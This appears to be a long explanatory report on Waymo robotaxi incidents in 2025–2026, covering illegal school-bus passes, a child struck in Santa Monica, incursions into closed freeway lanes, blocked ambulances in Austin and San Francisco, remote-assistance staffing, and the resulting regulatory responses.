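Just before 8 a.m., an empty Waymo was driving east on a five-lane street in Austin. A westbound school bus had stopped to pick up students, with red lights flashing and two stop arms out. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus in the adjacent lane. The Waymo sent its remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. While it waited, a fourth human driver went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, followed by the car behind it.

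Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them driven by humans. The Waymo had done better than those five until a human agent gave it the wrong answer. The November update could not have prevented this, because it only stopped the software from moving quickly out of a bus's way. Waymo could let agents tell a car to stay stopped, but not to proceed while its cameras still show flashing lights. A car might then get stuck behind a bus with faulty lights, but that seems a much smaller problem.

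The NTSB opened its investigation in late January. It is also looking at a January 14 case, in which a Waymo passed a bus on a special-needs route, and another case from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman wrote that the December recall had not fully fixed the problem. He expects the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which would put it between early 2027 and early 2028.

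On November 6, 2026, NHTSA closed its original inquiry and opened a recall query, which examines whether a recall fixed the defect. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The article also mentions six violations that Atlanta's public schools recorded, separate from Austin's.

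NHTSA has not published its total count, so "most" could mean fifteen incidents or a hundred. In its query, NHTSA also did not find that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that Waymo replied that it has had no citations for such incidents since March.

NHTSA and Waymo could both be right if the violations continued through the winter and then mostly stopped after later changes. That would fit the last publicly known case in Austin, which was on March 25. But schools were closed for much of the time since March, and a car can pass a bus without anyone issuing a citation. Austin's January case is so well documented because the bus had cameras pointed at passing traffic. In a district without such cameras, someone would have to notice the car and report it.

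### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes a collision in Santa Monica at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. A Waymo had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned, empty, onto a side street. Five vehicles were waiting at a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and ran across the street, between it and the large SUV in front. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph. It braked, hit her with the front right of the car, and stopped almost immediately. She fell, got up and walked to the curb. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance. A remote assistance agent called 911.

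According to School Bus Fleet, Waymo said the child "suddenly entered the roadway" from behind an SUV. The company said its car slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said its model predicted that a fully attentive human driver in the same position would have hit her at about 14 mph. A car at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy it has at 6 mph, so if the model is right, the software's quick reaction prevented a much worse injury.

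The claim compares reactions, though, and assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. A careful driver might have gone slower outside a school at drop-off time. By a rough calculation, a car going 15 mph that braked equally hard from the same spot would have stopped before reaching her. Braking equally hard over the same distance reduces the square of the speed by the same amount. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph reduces it by 253 (289 − 36), which is more than the 225 (15 squared) needed to stop from 15 mph. The calculation leaves out that a slower car would also have arrived a moment later, when she was somewhere else.

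The speed limit at that spot was 25 mph, so the Waymo was well within it. But a 15 mph school zone had ended about 40 feet earlier, a distance the car would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. Many human drivers would have been going faster.

NHTSA is investigating whether a Waymo car that struck a child near a school was careful enough given the time of day, the school and the children nearby (*Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school*, 2026). A crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were also in the area. The investigation also covers speed limits and what the car did after the impact. Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has announced a conclusion.

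### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo opened freeways to public riders in November 2025. Within six months its cars were driving into construction zones.

Waymo's NHTSA filing for the June recall records six cases in which a car drove past signs closing a ramp and entered a scheduled construction zone, one in Phoenix on April 11, 2026, and five more on April 19. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to news of closures. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall* (Barmann, 2026) quotes a passenger who posted that the car "blasted through cones" and sped away from the police. Waymo restricted freeway driving again on May 19.

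The filing gives two possible causes: the software failed to recognize the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding some other hazard. The filing doesn't name the other hazards, but on a fast road they might include a truck drifting out of its lane or a car braking suddenly, which the software might try to avoid by steering through a gap between cones.

Waymo's update made its cars better at recognizing construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made a car slow down when it might be in one. Every driverless car had the update by June 29. According to the filing, the cars returned to freeways on June 25, but *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on July 29. The first month was probably limited testing.

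Waymo's cars kept entering closed lanes after the fix. Rivers reports eight such incidents between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. The November 9 incidents appear to involve the three cars that entered a work zone on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. Including the spring cases, there were at least 24 entries into closed freeway lanes or work zones in seven months, even though Waymo had made changes after each earlier group of incidents.

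The next day, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get past a traffic break, in which police weave across the lanes to slow the traffic behind them, often so that crews can clear something ahead. Rivers writes that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder before an officer blocked its way.

The California DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11, two days after the Burlingame incident. The order covers both testing and passenger service, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The department called Waymo's freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars had repeatedly entered zones where people were working, despite the changes Waymo had made after May. Waymo can return once it shows that its cars safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from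 California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

The order did not restrict Waymo's service on surface streets, so it was much milder than the 2023 suspension that took Cruise's driverless cars off California's roads.

By November 17 Waymo had stopped freeway driving everywhere else too. Until then it had offered freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix, Miami and Austin, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Waymo told ABC News that the incidents the DMV cited involved no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the state to return.

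Waymo's cars were still off the freeways at the start of December 2026. Waymo filed a recall for closed lanes in the week after the order became public, but the recall had no software fix as of November 30. The DMV has set no end date for its restriction.

California moved much faster than the federal government because it could change Waymo's permit. NHTSA took almost a year after the school-bus fix to open a formal inquiry into whether the fix had worked, and the NTSB can only make recommendations. The DMV also had less reason to wait a second time, because it had let Waymo return in the summer after an update that turned out to be inadequate.

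### Floods and hand signals

The May recall began with one incident on April 20, when an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but still drove into it. Waymo warned in its NHTSA filing that a car can lose control in such water.

Waymo responded the same day by limiting where and when its cars could drive if a higher-speed road might flood. The limits are a reasonable stopgap, but they depend on knowing about the risk in advance, and flash floods can be very local. Waymo was still developing the permanent fix when it filed.

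The second November recall was filed because Waymo's cars did not always stay stopped at intersections where an officer was directing traffic by hand. Drivers must follow the officer even when the signals contradict the traffic light. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan describes this failure and the freeway incidents as part of a general difficulty in following human instructions. Waymo had installed a fix for the hand-signal problem before it filed the recall.

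Two recalls in five months for cars entering closed freeway lanes suggest that the first remedy was too narrow. Waymo described the November recalls as a standard part of its approach to safety. The company did find some of these faults itself, and a company is legally expected to file a recall once it identifies a safety defect.

### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, something temporary had replaced the usual rules of the road. A stopped bus briefly closes a lane to traffic, cones close a lane that the car's stored map shows as open, or an officer's hand signal overrides a green light. These situations are rare compared with ordinary intersections and vary a lot, so software has fewer examples to learn from. The software also often has to work out what a person wants, as when a police car weaves across a freeway to hold everyone back.

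The cars often detected the problem but responded wrongly. In Atlanta, the car stopped for the bus before driving around it, and the car on the flooded road detected the water. Waymo's explanations for the school-bus and construction-zone recalls both involve software that prioritized the wrong goal. Better sensors would do little to fix that, and an update that corrects one conflict between goals can leave others in place.

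The Santa Monica crash fits this pattern less well, because the street was open and the usual rules applied. The question there is how much a car should slow down for a danger it can't see yet.

The errors also come in groups. Seven cars made a similar mistake in the Bay Area on one day, and five did in Phoenix. Human drivers make mistakes more or less independently, but every Waymo of the same generation runs nearly the same software, so if one car mishandles a road layout, others probably will too. The shared software also lets Waymo fix every car quickly, and it updated the whole fleet in under two weeks for both the school-bus and construction-zone recalls.

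### How the crash rate can stay low

A violation leads to a crash only if someone is in the way and the car fails to avoid them. Waymo noted in its school-bus filing that the cars' pedestrian detection kept working while they drove past buses, which probably helps explain why nobody was hurt. But only 26 passes had been recorded in Austin and Atlanta by December 1, 2025, and no collisions in 26 passes is statistically consistent with a collision risk of up to about 11% per pass. The real risk is very likely far lower, but 26 passes are too few to show that.

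The crash rate would barely have changed even if one of those passes had injured a child. Waymo would have had 184 injury crashes through June 2026 instead of 183, and the reduction in its crash rate compared with human drivers would still round to 82%. The rate averages hundreds of millions of miles of mostly ordinary driving, so excellent driving at intersections can hide quite bad driving around school buses.

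The closed-lane incidents were not very rare, though. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo's cars drove about 23 million miles on all roads between October 1 and November 9, so the eleven incidents work out to about one every 2 million miles. At its usual rate, Waymo would have had around 15 injury crashes over the same distance. The 82% figure also leaves out freeways.

It is hard to say whether human drivers obey these temporary rules any better. Waymo's Safety Board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the December recall, but the filing doesn't include the numbers, and five people drove past that one bus in Austin. A person who ignores a stop arm may get a ticket, but a fault in Waymo's software can affect 3,000 cars at once.

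## What happened when a Waymo car blocked an ambulance in Austin?

Early on Sunday, March 1, 2026, a Waymo with nobody in it stopped across a street in downtown Austin and blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting. A police officer got in and drove it away within about three minutes. The head of the local emergency medical service doesn't believe the delay harmed any patient.

A second blockage that night got much less attention but may have been worse. Three blocks from the shooting, four or five Waymos stood in front of a line of ambulances while police and firefighters tried for several minutes to wave the cars on.

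### Minute by minute

The gunman fired a pistol from an SUV into a crowd outside Buford's, a bar on West Sixth Street, then parked and continued on foot with a rifle. He killed three people and injured 15. Austin Police's *APD Investigates the March 1, 2026, Officer-Involved Shooting* (2026) gives the official chronology, and Community Impact's *Central Austin Edition* (2026) printed a chronology from the city that also covers the medics' response. The best sources on the Waymo are EMS commander Roger Patterson's testimony, which The Austin Chronicle reported, and a bystander's video, which Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes almost second by second.

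| Time (a.m.) | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1:57 | First 911 call | Community Impact |
| 1:59 | First police arrive; dispatchers send the first EMS units | Community Impact |
| 2:00 | First EMS units arrive | Community Impact |
| 2:02 | Medics reach the first patient | Community Impact |
| 2:03 | Police shoot the gunman | Austin Police |
| About 2:06 | A Waymo stops across Nueces Street in front of an ambulance | The Austin Chronicle |
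| About 2:08 or 2:09 | An officer drives the Waymo into a parking garage | Estimate from Axios |
| Minutes later | Four or five Waymos hold up ambulances at Sixth and Guadalupe | The Austin Chronicle |

The times are rounded, and the sources differ slightly. Police say the first calls came at 1:58 and that officers and medics both arrived within 57 seconds. The city's table lists a later arrival for the medics. But it is fairly certain that medics were already treating people and police had already shot the gunman when the Waymo stopped.

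The Waymo was on its way to a customer who had hailed it after the shooting. The nearly two-minute video shows the car sideways across the street, about a block and a half from the bar, with the ambulance behind it and people shouting at it to go. Fox News' *Waymo autonomous car blocks ambulance crew responding to deadly Austin mass shooting* describes the car as moving and stopping intermittently. About 30 seconds into the video, a police officer arrived and scanned a QR code on the car's side to reach Waymo's staff. After another 30 seconds, he got into the front seat. He then needed nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and drive the car into the garage.

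Axios' *Waymo robotaxi blocks EMS responding to Austin mass shooting* (2026), published two days earlier, reports that the officer talked to Waymo through the car's speaker system. It doesn't mention the code, but he may have used both.

Estimates of how long the car blocked the street range from about a minute, in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), to the "few minutes" police gave at an April hearing, according to Texas Public Radio's *Austin first responders highlight concerns with self-driving vehicles during emergencies* (2026). The video supports an estimate of about two minutes, plus however long the car had been there before filming began. Waymo, which had no reason to exaggerate, put the whole episode at under three minutes, so two to three minutes is probably right.

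*Video shows Waymo robo-taxi stopped in the road blocking first responders* (Natario, 2026) reports that the ambulance turned around, and Patterson confirmed that it took another route. EMS spokesperson Christa Stedman said the officer moved the car so that EMS units "could proceed", which must refer to later vehicles.

### The cars at Guadalupe Street

Firefighters had set up a corridor for ambulances between Sixth and Seventh streets when the second blockage formed. Battalion Chief Matt Holmes told the April hearing that police and firefighters tried to direct the Waymos south with hand signals. The cars stayed where they were through several cycles of the traffic light. They moved only after responders contacted Waymo's remote assistance staff.

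Counts of the cars differ slightly. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1543* (2026) includes a Spectrum News headline that gives "as many as 5" for the whole response, while adding the car on Nueces Street to Holmes's count gives five or six.

The two blockages had different causes. The car on Nueces Street got stuck partway through a turn, and someone had to drive it out. The cars at Guadalupe didn't respond to people directing traffic, but they could still drive and moved on once remote staff were involved. Police Lieutenant William White told the hearing that his department had noticed driverless cars struggling with people directing traffic since July 2023. He was talking about driverless cars in general, not only Waymo's.

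Holmes also described a fire in October 2025 where a Waymo drove into the scene and backed over a hose. When the hose filled with pressurized water, the car was stuck on top of it.

### Did the delay hurt anyone?

Stedman told Axios that the Waymo "did briefly interfere with access for one ambulance", but without "a significant impact to patient care". EMS Chief Robert Luckritz went a little further at a press conference, saying "we don't believe it had any impact on patient outcomes", according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin 6th Street shooting*.

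The city's timeline supports them, since medics had reached the first patient about four minutes before the Waymo stopped. But the first crews at a shooting can't carry everyone. Hospitals treated 16 gunshot victims that night, so many ambulances had to get through. An EMS assistant chief told Community Impact that someone who has been shot can bleed to death very quickly.

No official has linked any of the deaths to the delay. But Stedman and Luckritz were giving their judgment, and neither said how long the detour took or whether that ambulance later carried a patient. They also gave their reassurances in March, when the debate was about only the car in the video. At the April hearing, city officials repeated that the blockage on Nueces Street had not affected patient care. The Austin Chronicle reports no similar assurance about the ambulances at Guadalupe, which seem to have waited longer.

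### Waymo's explanation

Waymo said its car "identified a road blockage and began executing a U-turn", according to FOX 7 Austin. CBS News' *Viral Austin video renews concerns over self‑driving cars in emergencies* gives a slightly different version, in which the car immediately started the turn to clear the way. The car may have turned both because it couldn't get through and to make room, but neither version explains why it stopped halfway.

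Axios suggested that the software was trying to balance two tasks at once. This is a guess from outside Waymo, but a plausible one, because a U-turn among emergency vehicles and fleeing people leaves few clear gaps. Philip Koopman, who studies the safety of driverless cars, told Axios that people are good at muddling through new situations, where machine learning does worst.

It is also unclear what Waymo's remote staff did before the officer arrived. Around 70 were on duty worldwide at any time, for more than 3,000 cars, and a more experienced team in the United States handled contact with police. The officer was in touch with Waymo while he took over the car. Waymo hasn't said publicly whether the car had already requested help, or how staff responded if it had. Remote staff can't steer the cars, so they may have been unable to do much for one stuck sideways in a crowd.

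Waymo also said its cars in Austin had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that figure does not include blocked ambulances.

### Should the car have been there?

Austin's dispatch software automatically emails robotaxi companies about an emergency, and the city then expects them to keep their cars 1,000 feet away for an hour, according to *Autonomous Vehicle Update* (Bray, 2025). This map boundary, which the cars shouldn't cross, is called a geofence.

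Council Member Paige Ellis, who chairs the city's Mobility Committee, told FOX 7 Austin that the companies took about half an hour after the city's alert to start keeping clear of the area. Waymo replied that it had placed its first avoidance zones "as soon as we learned of an incident from the city", then expanded them as the city clarified how serious it was.

These accounts may be compatible. Patterson said the zone was "significantly smaller" than 1,000 feet, so Waymo could have drawn a small zone promptly and taken half an hour to enlarge it. Ellis would then be timing how long Waymo took to enlarge the zone, while Waymo would be timing how long it took to draw the first one. Neither side has published timestamps that would show whether this happened.

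Waymo's explanation is still not very satisfying. The city expected a 1,000-foot zone from the start, so Waymo shouldn't have needed to learn the scale of the shooting before drawing one. But Austin had no power to enforce that expectation.

Ellis called the half hour "an active shooter situation", though police had shot the gunman by 2:03. Responders may not have known right away that he had acted alone.

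A full-size zone would probably have prevented the blockage on Nueces Street if Waymo had applied it within a few minutes. Cross streets in that part of downtown are roughly 350 feet apart, so the car was about 500 feet from the bar. The corner of Sixth and Guadalupe is three blocks from the bar, or a little over 1,000 feet, so even a zone drawn exactly as the city asked might have left the cars there just outside it.

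Waymo told Axios that it had since expanded the zones its cars avoid after an emergency alert. For significant events, the new zones match or exceed what the city requested, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin first responders raise concerns about self-driving vehicles*.

### The hearing Waymo skipped

Five council members wrote to Waymo on March 11. They called it "unacceptable" that emergency workers had to stop and move a car, and invited the company to a joint meeting of the Public Safety and Mobility committees on April 29. The Friday before the meeting, Waymo told the council it would not come, according to *April 29 Special Called Joint Committee Meeting on Autonomous Vehicles* (Qadri, 2026). Zohaib "Zo" Qadri represents the district where the shooting took place.

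Waymo said it had already answered every question in private briefings for the five members' offices, more than 15 city employees, and top state officials. A Waymo product director told Axios that a public forum was probably not the best way to discuss the details. Council Member Krista Laine responded that private talks matter but the public deserved to hear the discussion, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo declines to meet with Austin leaders to discuss interactions*.

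Waymo has a point that engineers and emergency planners can get more done in a private meeting. But its detailed account of the night is confidential, so the public can't check its version of the half-hour delay or find out why the car stopped.

The meeting went ahead with briefings from police, fire, EMS and transportation staff, as planned in Austin City Council's *April 29, 2026 Public Safety Committee Special Called Meeting* (2026). City staff asked every robotaxi company to:

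- draw geofences around serious emergencies
- share its disaster plans
- join the city's emergency planning
- meet regularly with the city about improvements

Shortly before the meeting, Qadri said Waymo had made no commitment, spoken or written, to adopt the solutions city staff had outlined. Holmes said the fire department had offered to stage practice scenes for Waymo with hoses, intersections and hand signals, but the company had not taken up the offer.

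### What the city can do

Austin keeps a public log of problems with driverless cars. In early March, the Texas Tribune (2026) counted 230 entries going back to 2023, and the total had reached 248 by the April hearing. Axios' *Austin shooting puts spotlight on Waymo* (2026) found 172 entries about Waymo since July 2024, and the city had classed a third of them as safety issues.

The log is more useful for showing what kinds of problems occur than how often. It contains only what residents and city departments report, and nobody independently verifies the entries. For 2024, it listed only two collisions involving driverless cars, while the Tribune counted just under two dozen in federal data.

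State law has barred Texas cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. Austin can fine a Waymo for bad parking, and its police can file a complaint in court over a moving violation, but the city can't require a geofence or suspend the service. Since May 28, companies have had to have authorization from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles and file a plan for emergency workers. Bray lists what the plan must cover, including how to contact the company and how to move a car safely. That should help an officer deal with a stuck car, but nothing on the list would keep the car away from the scene.

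The city also wants the state to let officers issue digital tickets and let the department restrict a company immediately after a serious crash. The department couldn't have used that power on March 1, because there was no crash.

Council members had hoped the April meeting would be the first of many. For the Mobility Committee's next two meetings, neither Austin City Council's *May 14, 2026 Mobility Committee Regular Meeting* (2026) nor its *September 3, 2026 Mobility Committee Regular Meeting* (2026) lists a robotaxi briefing. The problem also came up in Dallas, where a deputy constable had to drive an empty Waymo out of the way of emergency crews after a fatal gas explosion, as DeLatte (2026) reported in June in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*. Moon (2026), in *NHTSA calls out autonomous cars for interfering with first responders*, reported that NHTSA said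 a month later it had found a "pattern" of driverless cars interfering with first responders.

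## Who should move a robotaxi that is stuck?

Waymo and San Francisco officials agree that police and firefighters too often end up moving stuck robotaxis. They haven't agreed on how quickly Waymo must send its own people, how many it needs on duty, or what it should pay when they don't arrive. The car that blocked an ambulance in Austin was gone within about three minutes. Ten weeks earlier, another Waymo had delayed an ambulance in San Francisco by 40 minutes.

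### From a question to a tow truck

When a Waymo's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a question to a remote assistance agent, such as whether the road ahead is closed. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the agents don't watch the cars continuously but wait for these requests. An agent answers the question or suggests a path, such as a way around a double-parked truck. The software can use the advice or reject it.

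Waymo can command a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph to get out of a traffic lane, which is the closest it comes to remote driving. Only some US staff can send the command, and as of February 2026 they had done so only in training, according to Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations*. At 2 mph a car covers its own length in about five seconds, so the command could clear a lane quickly if nobody was standing in front of it.

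If advice doesn't get the car moving, Waymo sends a roadside crew to drive or tow it. An old Waymo help page told riders that someone in a yellow safety vest would reach them "within a few minutes".

Police or firefighters are often the first to reach a stuck robotaxi. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed with the CPUC on behalf of several city departments, describes what a fire crew does. The firefighters first try to direct the car with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to Waymo's staff through a speaker and microphone on the outside of the car. If the staff can't get the car to move, Waymo can release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away.

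### Are 70 agents enough?

Roughly 70 remote agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. Axios reported that half were in Arizona or Michigan and half were in two cities in the Philippines.

Waymo's cars in California made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in the third quarter of 2026, according to the CPUC data that Hubbard examined. That is about 1,760 a day, or 4 for every 100 rides. Passengers experience fewer, because nearly half the miles were driven empty. At 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles, a passenger on an average 4.25-mile trip has about a 2% chance of experiencing a stop, if empty and occupied cars need help equally often.

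If cars in the rest of the country need help as often as California's, 4 million miles a week would produce about 117 stops an hour nationwide, or fewer than two for each of the 70 agents. The real workload is probably higher, since a count of stops may miss requests that cars send while still moving. Seventy agents still look like plenty for an ordinary day, but not for times when hundreds of cars need help at once.

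### Senator Markey's inquiry

On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to Waymo, Tesla, Zoox and four other companies to ask how they use remote staff. At a Senate hearing the next day, Waymo's chief safety officer revealed that some of its remote staff were in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

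Senator Edward J. Markey's office published the results in *Remote Back Seat Operators* on March 31, 2026. None of the seven companies would tell Markey how often remote staff step in. Waymo was the only one with agents overseas, and it required them to hold a local driver's license rather than an American one. Tesla said its remote staff can drive a car themselves at up to 10 mph.

The report also criticizes the delay on Waymo's overseas connections. A signal typically takes 250 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an agent abroad, compared with 150 for an agent in the United States. The report cites research that found 300 milliseconds can be dangerous for remote driving, where someone steers in real time. Waymo's agents usually advise a car that has already stopped, so an extra tenth of a second matters much less than how long the car waits for a free agent, which neither of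 Waymo's figures measures.

The concern about licenses is more serious, since an agent may have to interpret an American traffic rule that doesn't exist where they learned to drive. But keeping the work in the United States wouldn't prevent every error, because the agent who wrongly cleared a Waymo to pass a school bus in Austin was in Michigan.

Markey was right that the public should know how often the cars need help. The CPUC data partly shows this for Waymo in California, but not how much difference the help made. A car stranded in an intersection and a question about a parked truck could each count as one stop.

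### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to roughly 30% of San Francisco and darkened traffic lights. Waymo's cars normally treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but some first request confirmation from remote agents. That evening, the agents received so many requests that they fell behind, and cars waited in traffic lanes and intersections.

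Waymo told the CPUC that 829 of its cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes, an average of almost two per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) later wrote that "over 1500" robotaxis had stalled. The agency almost certainly mistook the number of stops for the number of cars.

Waymo says that in 96% of the stops, the car drove on without anyone having to retrieve it. The other 4% come to about 64 stops, which matches SFCTA's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo's own crews or tow trucks handled most of those. SFCTA counts at least two cars that first responders moved, while SFMTA found at least four such incidents.

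The 96% doesn't show how long the streets were blocked, though. A car that sat across an intersection for half an hour and then drove off would count as a success. Waymo gave the CPUC details about individual stops but claimed confidentiality, so the city couldn't see where the cars stopped or for how long.

SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Seven of the 42 involved Waymos blocking public transit, and one transit vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Waymo suspended service at 5:55 p.m., which stops new trips but doesn't move cars that are already stuck, and reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m.

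Three of the cars got in the fire department's way. The first crew to reach the burning substation, at 2:20 p.m., found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it so other units could get in. Later, a fire unit on its way to a building fire found another Waymo completely blocking Grant Avenue. Dispatchers called Waymo about it at 5:43, and one was still on hold ten minutes later.

The ambulance had the longest delay. Dispatchers sent it at 5:14, and a disabled Waymo blocked it on the way. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 to have the car moved, then again at 5:55 to ask when a crew would arrive. The ambulance reached its destination 40 minutes late. SFMTA doesn't report what happened to the patient, or why the ambulance couldn't take another route, as the one in Austin did.

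Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times that evening and spent more than two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The 911 center was handling about 40% more calls than usual and needed those dispatchers for other calls. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, eventually contacted the company himself. He had also had to do so in June 2025, after dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without getting an effective response.

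At a city hearing on March 2, 2026, Waymo apologized and said it had adjusted its software, trained its hotline staff further, and set up a way to handle the most urgent problems first. But SFCTA reports that the company declined to tell the supervisors how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many cars it had for each remote operator, or when it would have more capacity. The supervisors could have estimated the ratio of cars to operators from the figures Waymo had published two weeks earlier, 70 agents and 3,000 cars. The other two answers would have been more useful for planning, and they remain unknown.

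The power cut was unusual, but San Francisco eventually expects a major earthquake, which could cut power and phone service across the city while buildings burn. SFMTA wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with each company's fleet, and drills to test them.

### Is it the fire department's job?

San Francisco's firefighters have complained about this for years. In August 2023 Jeanine Nicholson, then the city's fire chief, said "it is not our job to babysit their vehicles", according to KALW (2023). Her department had recorded 55 incidents with driverless cars in six months, including five in the previous week.

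By July 2026 the department had 31 internal reports of such incidents, its spokesman Mariano Elias told ABC7 San Francisco (*SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). This may not be an improvement on the 55 counted in 2023, even though Waymo had many more cars by 2026, because the article doesn't give the period the 31 reports cover and the 2023 count included Cruise. The newer count also includes an incident only if an officer writes it up and sends it to a deputy chief, so it probably misses many short delays.

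Either number is tiny compared with the department's workload. It handles about 507 calls a day on average, or 185,000 a year, so even a hundred blocked crews a year would affect about one call in 1,850. A minute's delay would make no difference to most of those calls, but it could matter a great deal for a cardiac arrest or a fast-growing fire, and nobody can tell in advance which call a stuck car will block.

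Elias said that crews drive around a Waymo if there is room. But fire engines have sometimes ended up facing one that detected the siren and stopped. Drivers should often stop for a siren, but on a narrow street the car has to back up or pull into a driveway to let the engine through. Firefighters can scan a code on the car to report the problem, but Elias said this works only some of the time.

Mary Ellen Carroll, who runs the city's Department of Emergency Management, testified that police and firefighters were having to "physically move" the cars, Futurism reported. Waymo's representatives agreed at the March hearing that emergency workers should be free to focus on emergencies.

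Waymo responds that its cars rarely need anyone to move them by hand, and the power-cut figures support that. It also offers local emergency workers hands-on training before it opens in a city, and GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices, describes a free online course that it created with Waymo. The training should shorten blockages, since the officer in Austin needed nearly a minute to turn off the automated driving. But it also prepares emergency workers to move stuck cars, which both sides say they shouldn't have to do.

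Remote agents cannot fix some breakdowns. On July 4, 2026, several Waymos ran out of battery power in San Francisco's holiday traffic and needed a tow. A week later Mayor Lurie told ABC7 that the companies "need to do better" but that he had seen improvements. Within weeks he asked the state for new standards, according to KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State*.

### Fees and sleeping passengers

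Connie Chan, a San Francisco supervisor, wants to charge companies for the city's time when a driverless car gets in the way of an emergency response or causes a false emergency report. The city attorney was drafting her proposed fee in July 2026, and Chan's office hoped it would take effect before the end of the year.

A fee based on the city's costs would probably be small for a single blocked fire engine. Its main benefit might be much better data than 31 internal reports provide, because the city would have to record every incident to bill for it.

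The part about false reports would probably cover sleeping passengers. A taxi driver can turn around and wake a sleeping passenger, but remote staff can only speak through the car's speakers. If nobody answers, they can't easily tell sleep from an overdose or a stroke. In early 2023 San Francisco officials complained about three 911 calls in which Cruise's staff had reported an unresponsive passenger who turned out to be asleep. Three calls about another company's cars are too little evidence to estimate how often this happens with Waymo.

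Calling 911 is still the right choice when a passenger might be dying. A company could reduce false alarms by sending its own staff to check, but only if they can get there about as fast as an ambulance.

### The federal demand

On July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote to driverless car developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency workers, according to CarPro's *NHTSA To Driverless Cars* (2026). His examples included cars that drove into emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, or failed to respond properly to flares, smoke and traffic cones.

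Morrison wrote that emergency scenes "are not rare or extreme 'edge cases'" and gave the companies until the end of July to explain how they would fix the problem, according to Axios' *Waymo called on the carpet for emergency scene responses* (2026). Axios noted that a human driver who obstructs an emergency crew can be fined or even jailed, but it was unclear what penalty NHTSA could impose on a company for the same thing.

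NHTSA's usual tool is the recall. A recall can lead to a software update that helps cars obey hand signals, but it can't make Waymo answer its phone or send a crew faster.

Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from the Bay Area, introduced a bill in July on driverless cars. Supporters say it would set national standards to keep the cars from getting in the way of emergency crews. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis blocking first responders* (2026) reports that San Francisco's leaders backed the bill.

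### What California's law requires

California already had some rules on communication. Since July 1, 2026, companies have had to keep a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each driverless car with a two-way voice link to a remote human operator. Staff must respond on that link within 30 seconds, according to *New Calif. Law Gives Police a Way to Cite Autonomous Vehicles*. Emergency officials can also order a company to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

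An order like that should keep cars that can still drive away from a fire, but it does nothing about a car that can't move. Conklin (2026), writing on behalf of the state's cities in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*, pointed out that state law also didn't require companies to send anyone to the scene.

Senate Bill 1246 fills that gap. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2028. The summary of the final law in CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026) lists these main duties:

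- **Local technicians:** a company must send one immediately after a crash or other incident, or when an emergency official or 911 center asks.
- **Fleet-wide failures:** if a failure could create a traffic hazard or slow emergency crews, the company must immediately tell the affected cities and counties where its cars are and what state they are in. It must also send technicians where needed to cars it can't recover remotely.
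- **Remote capacity:** its communications must be able to handle the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once.
- **Remote drivers:** they must be in the United States and hold a license valid in California.
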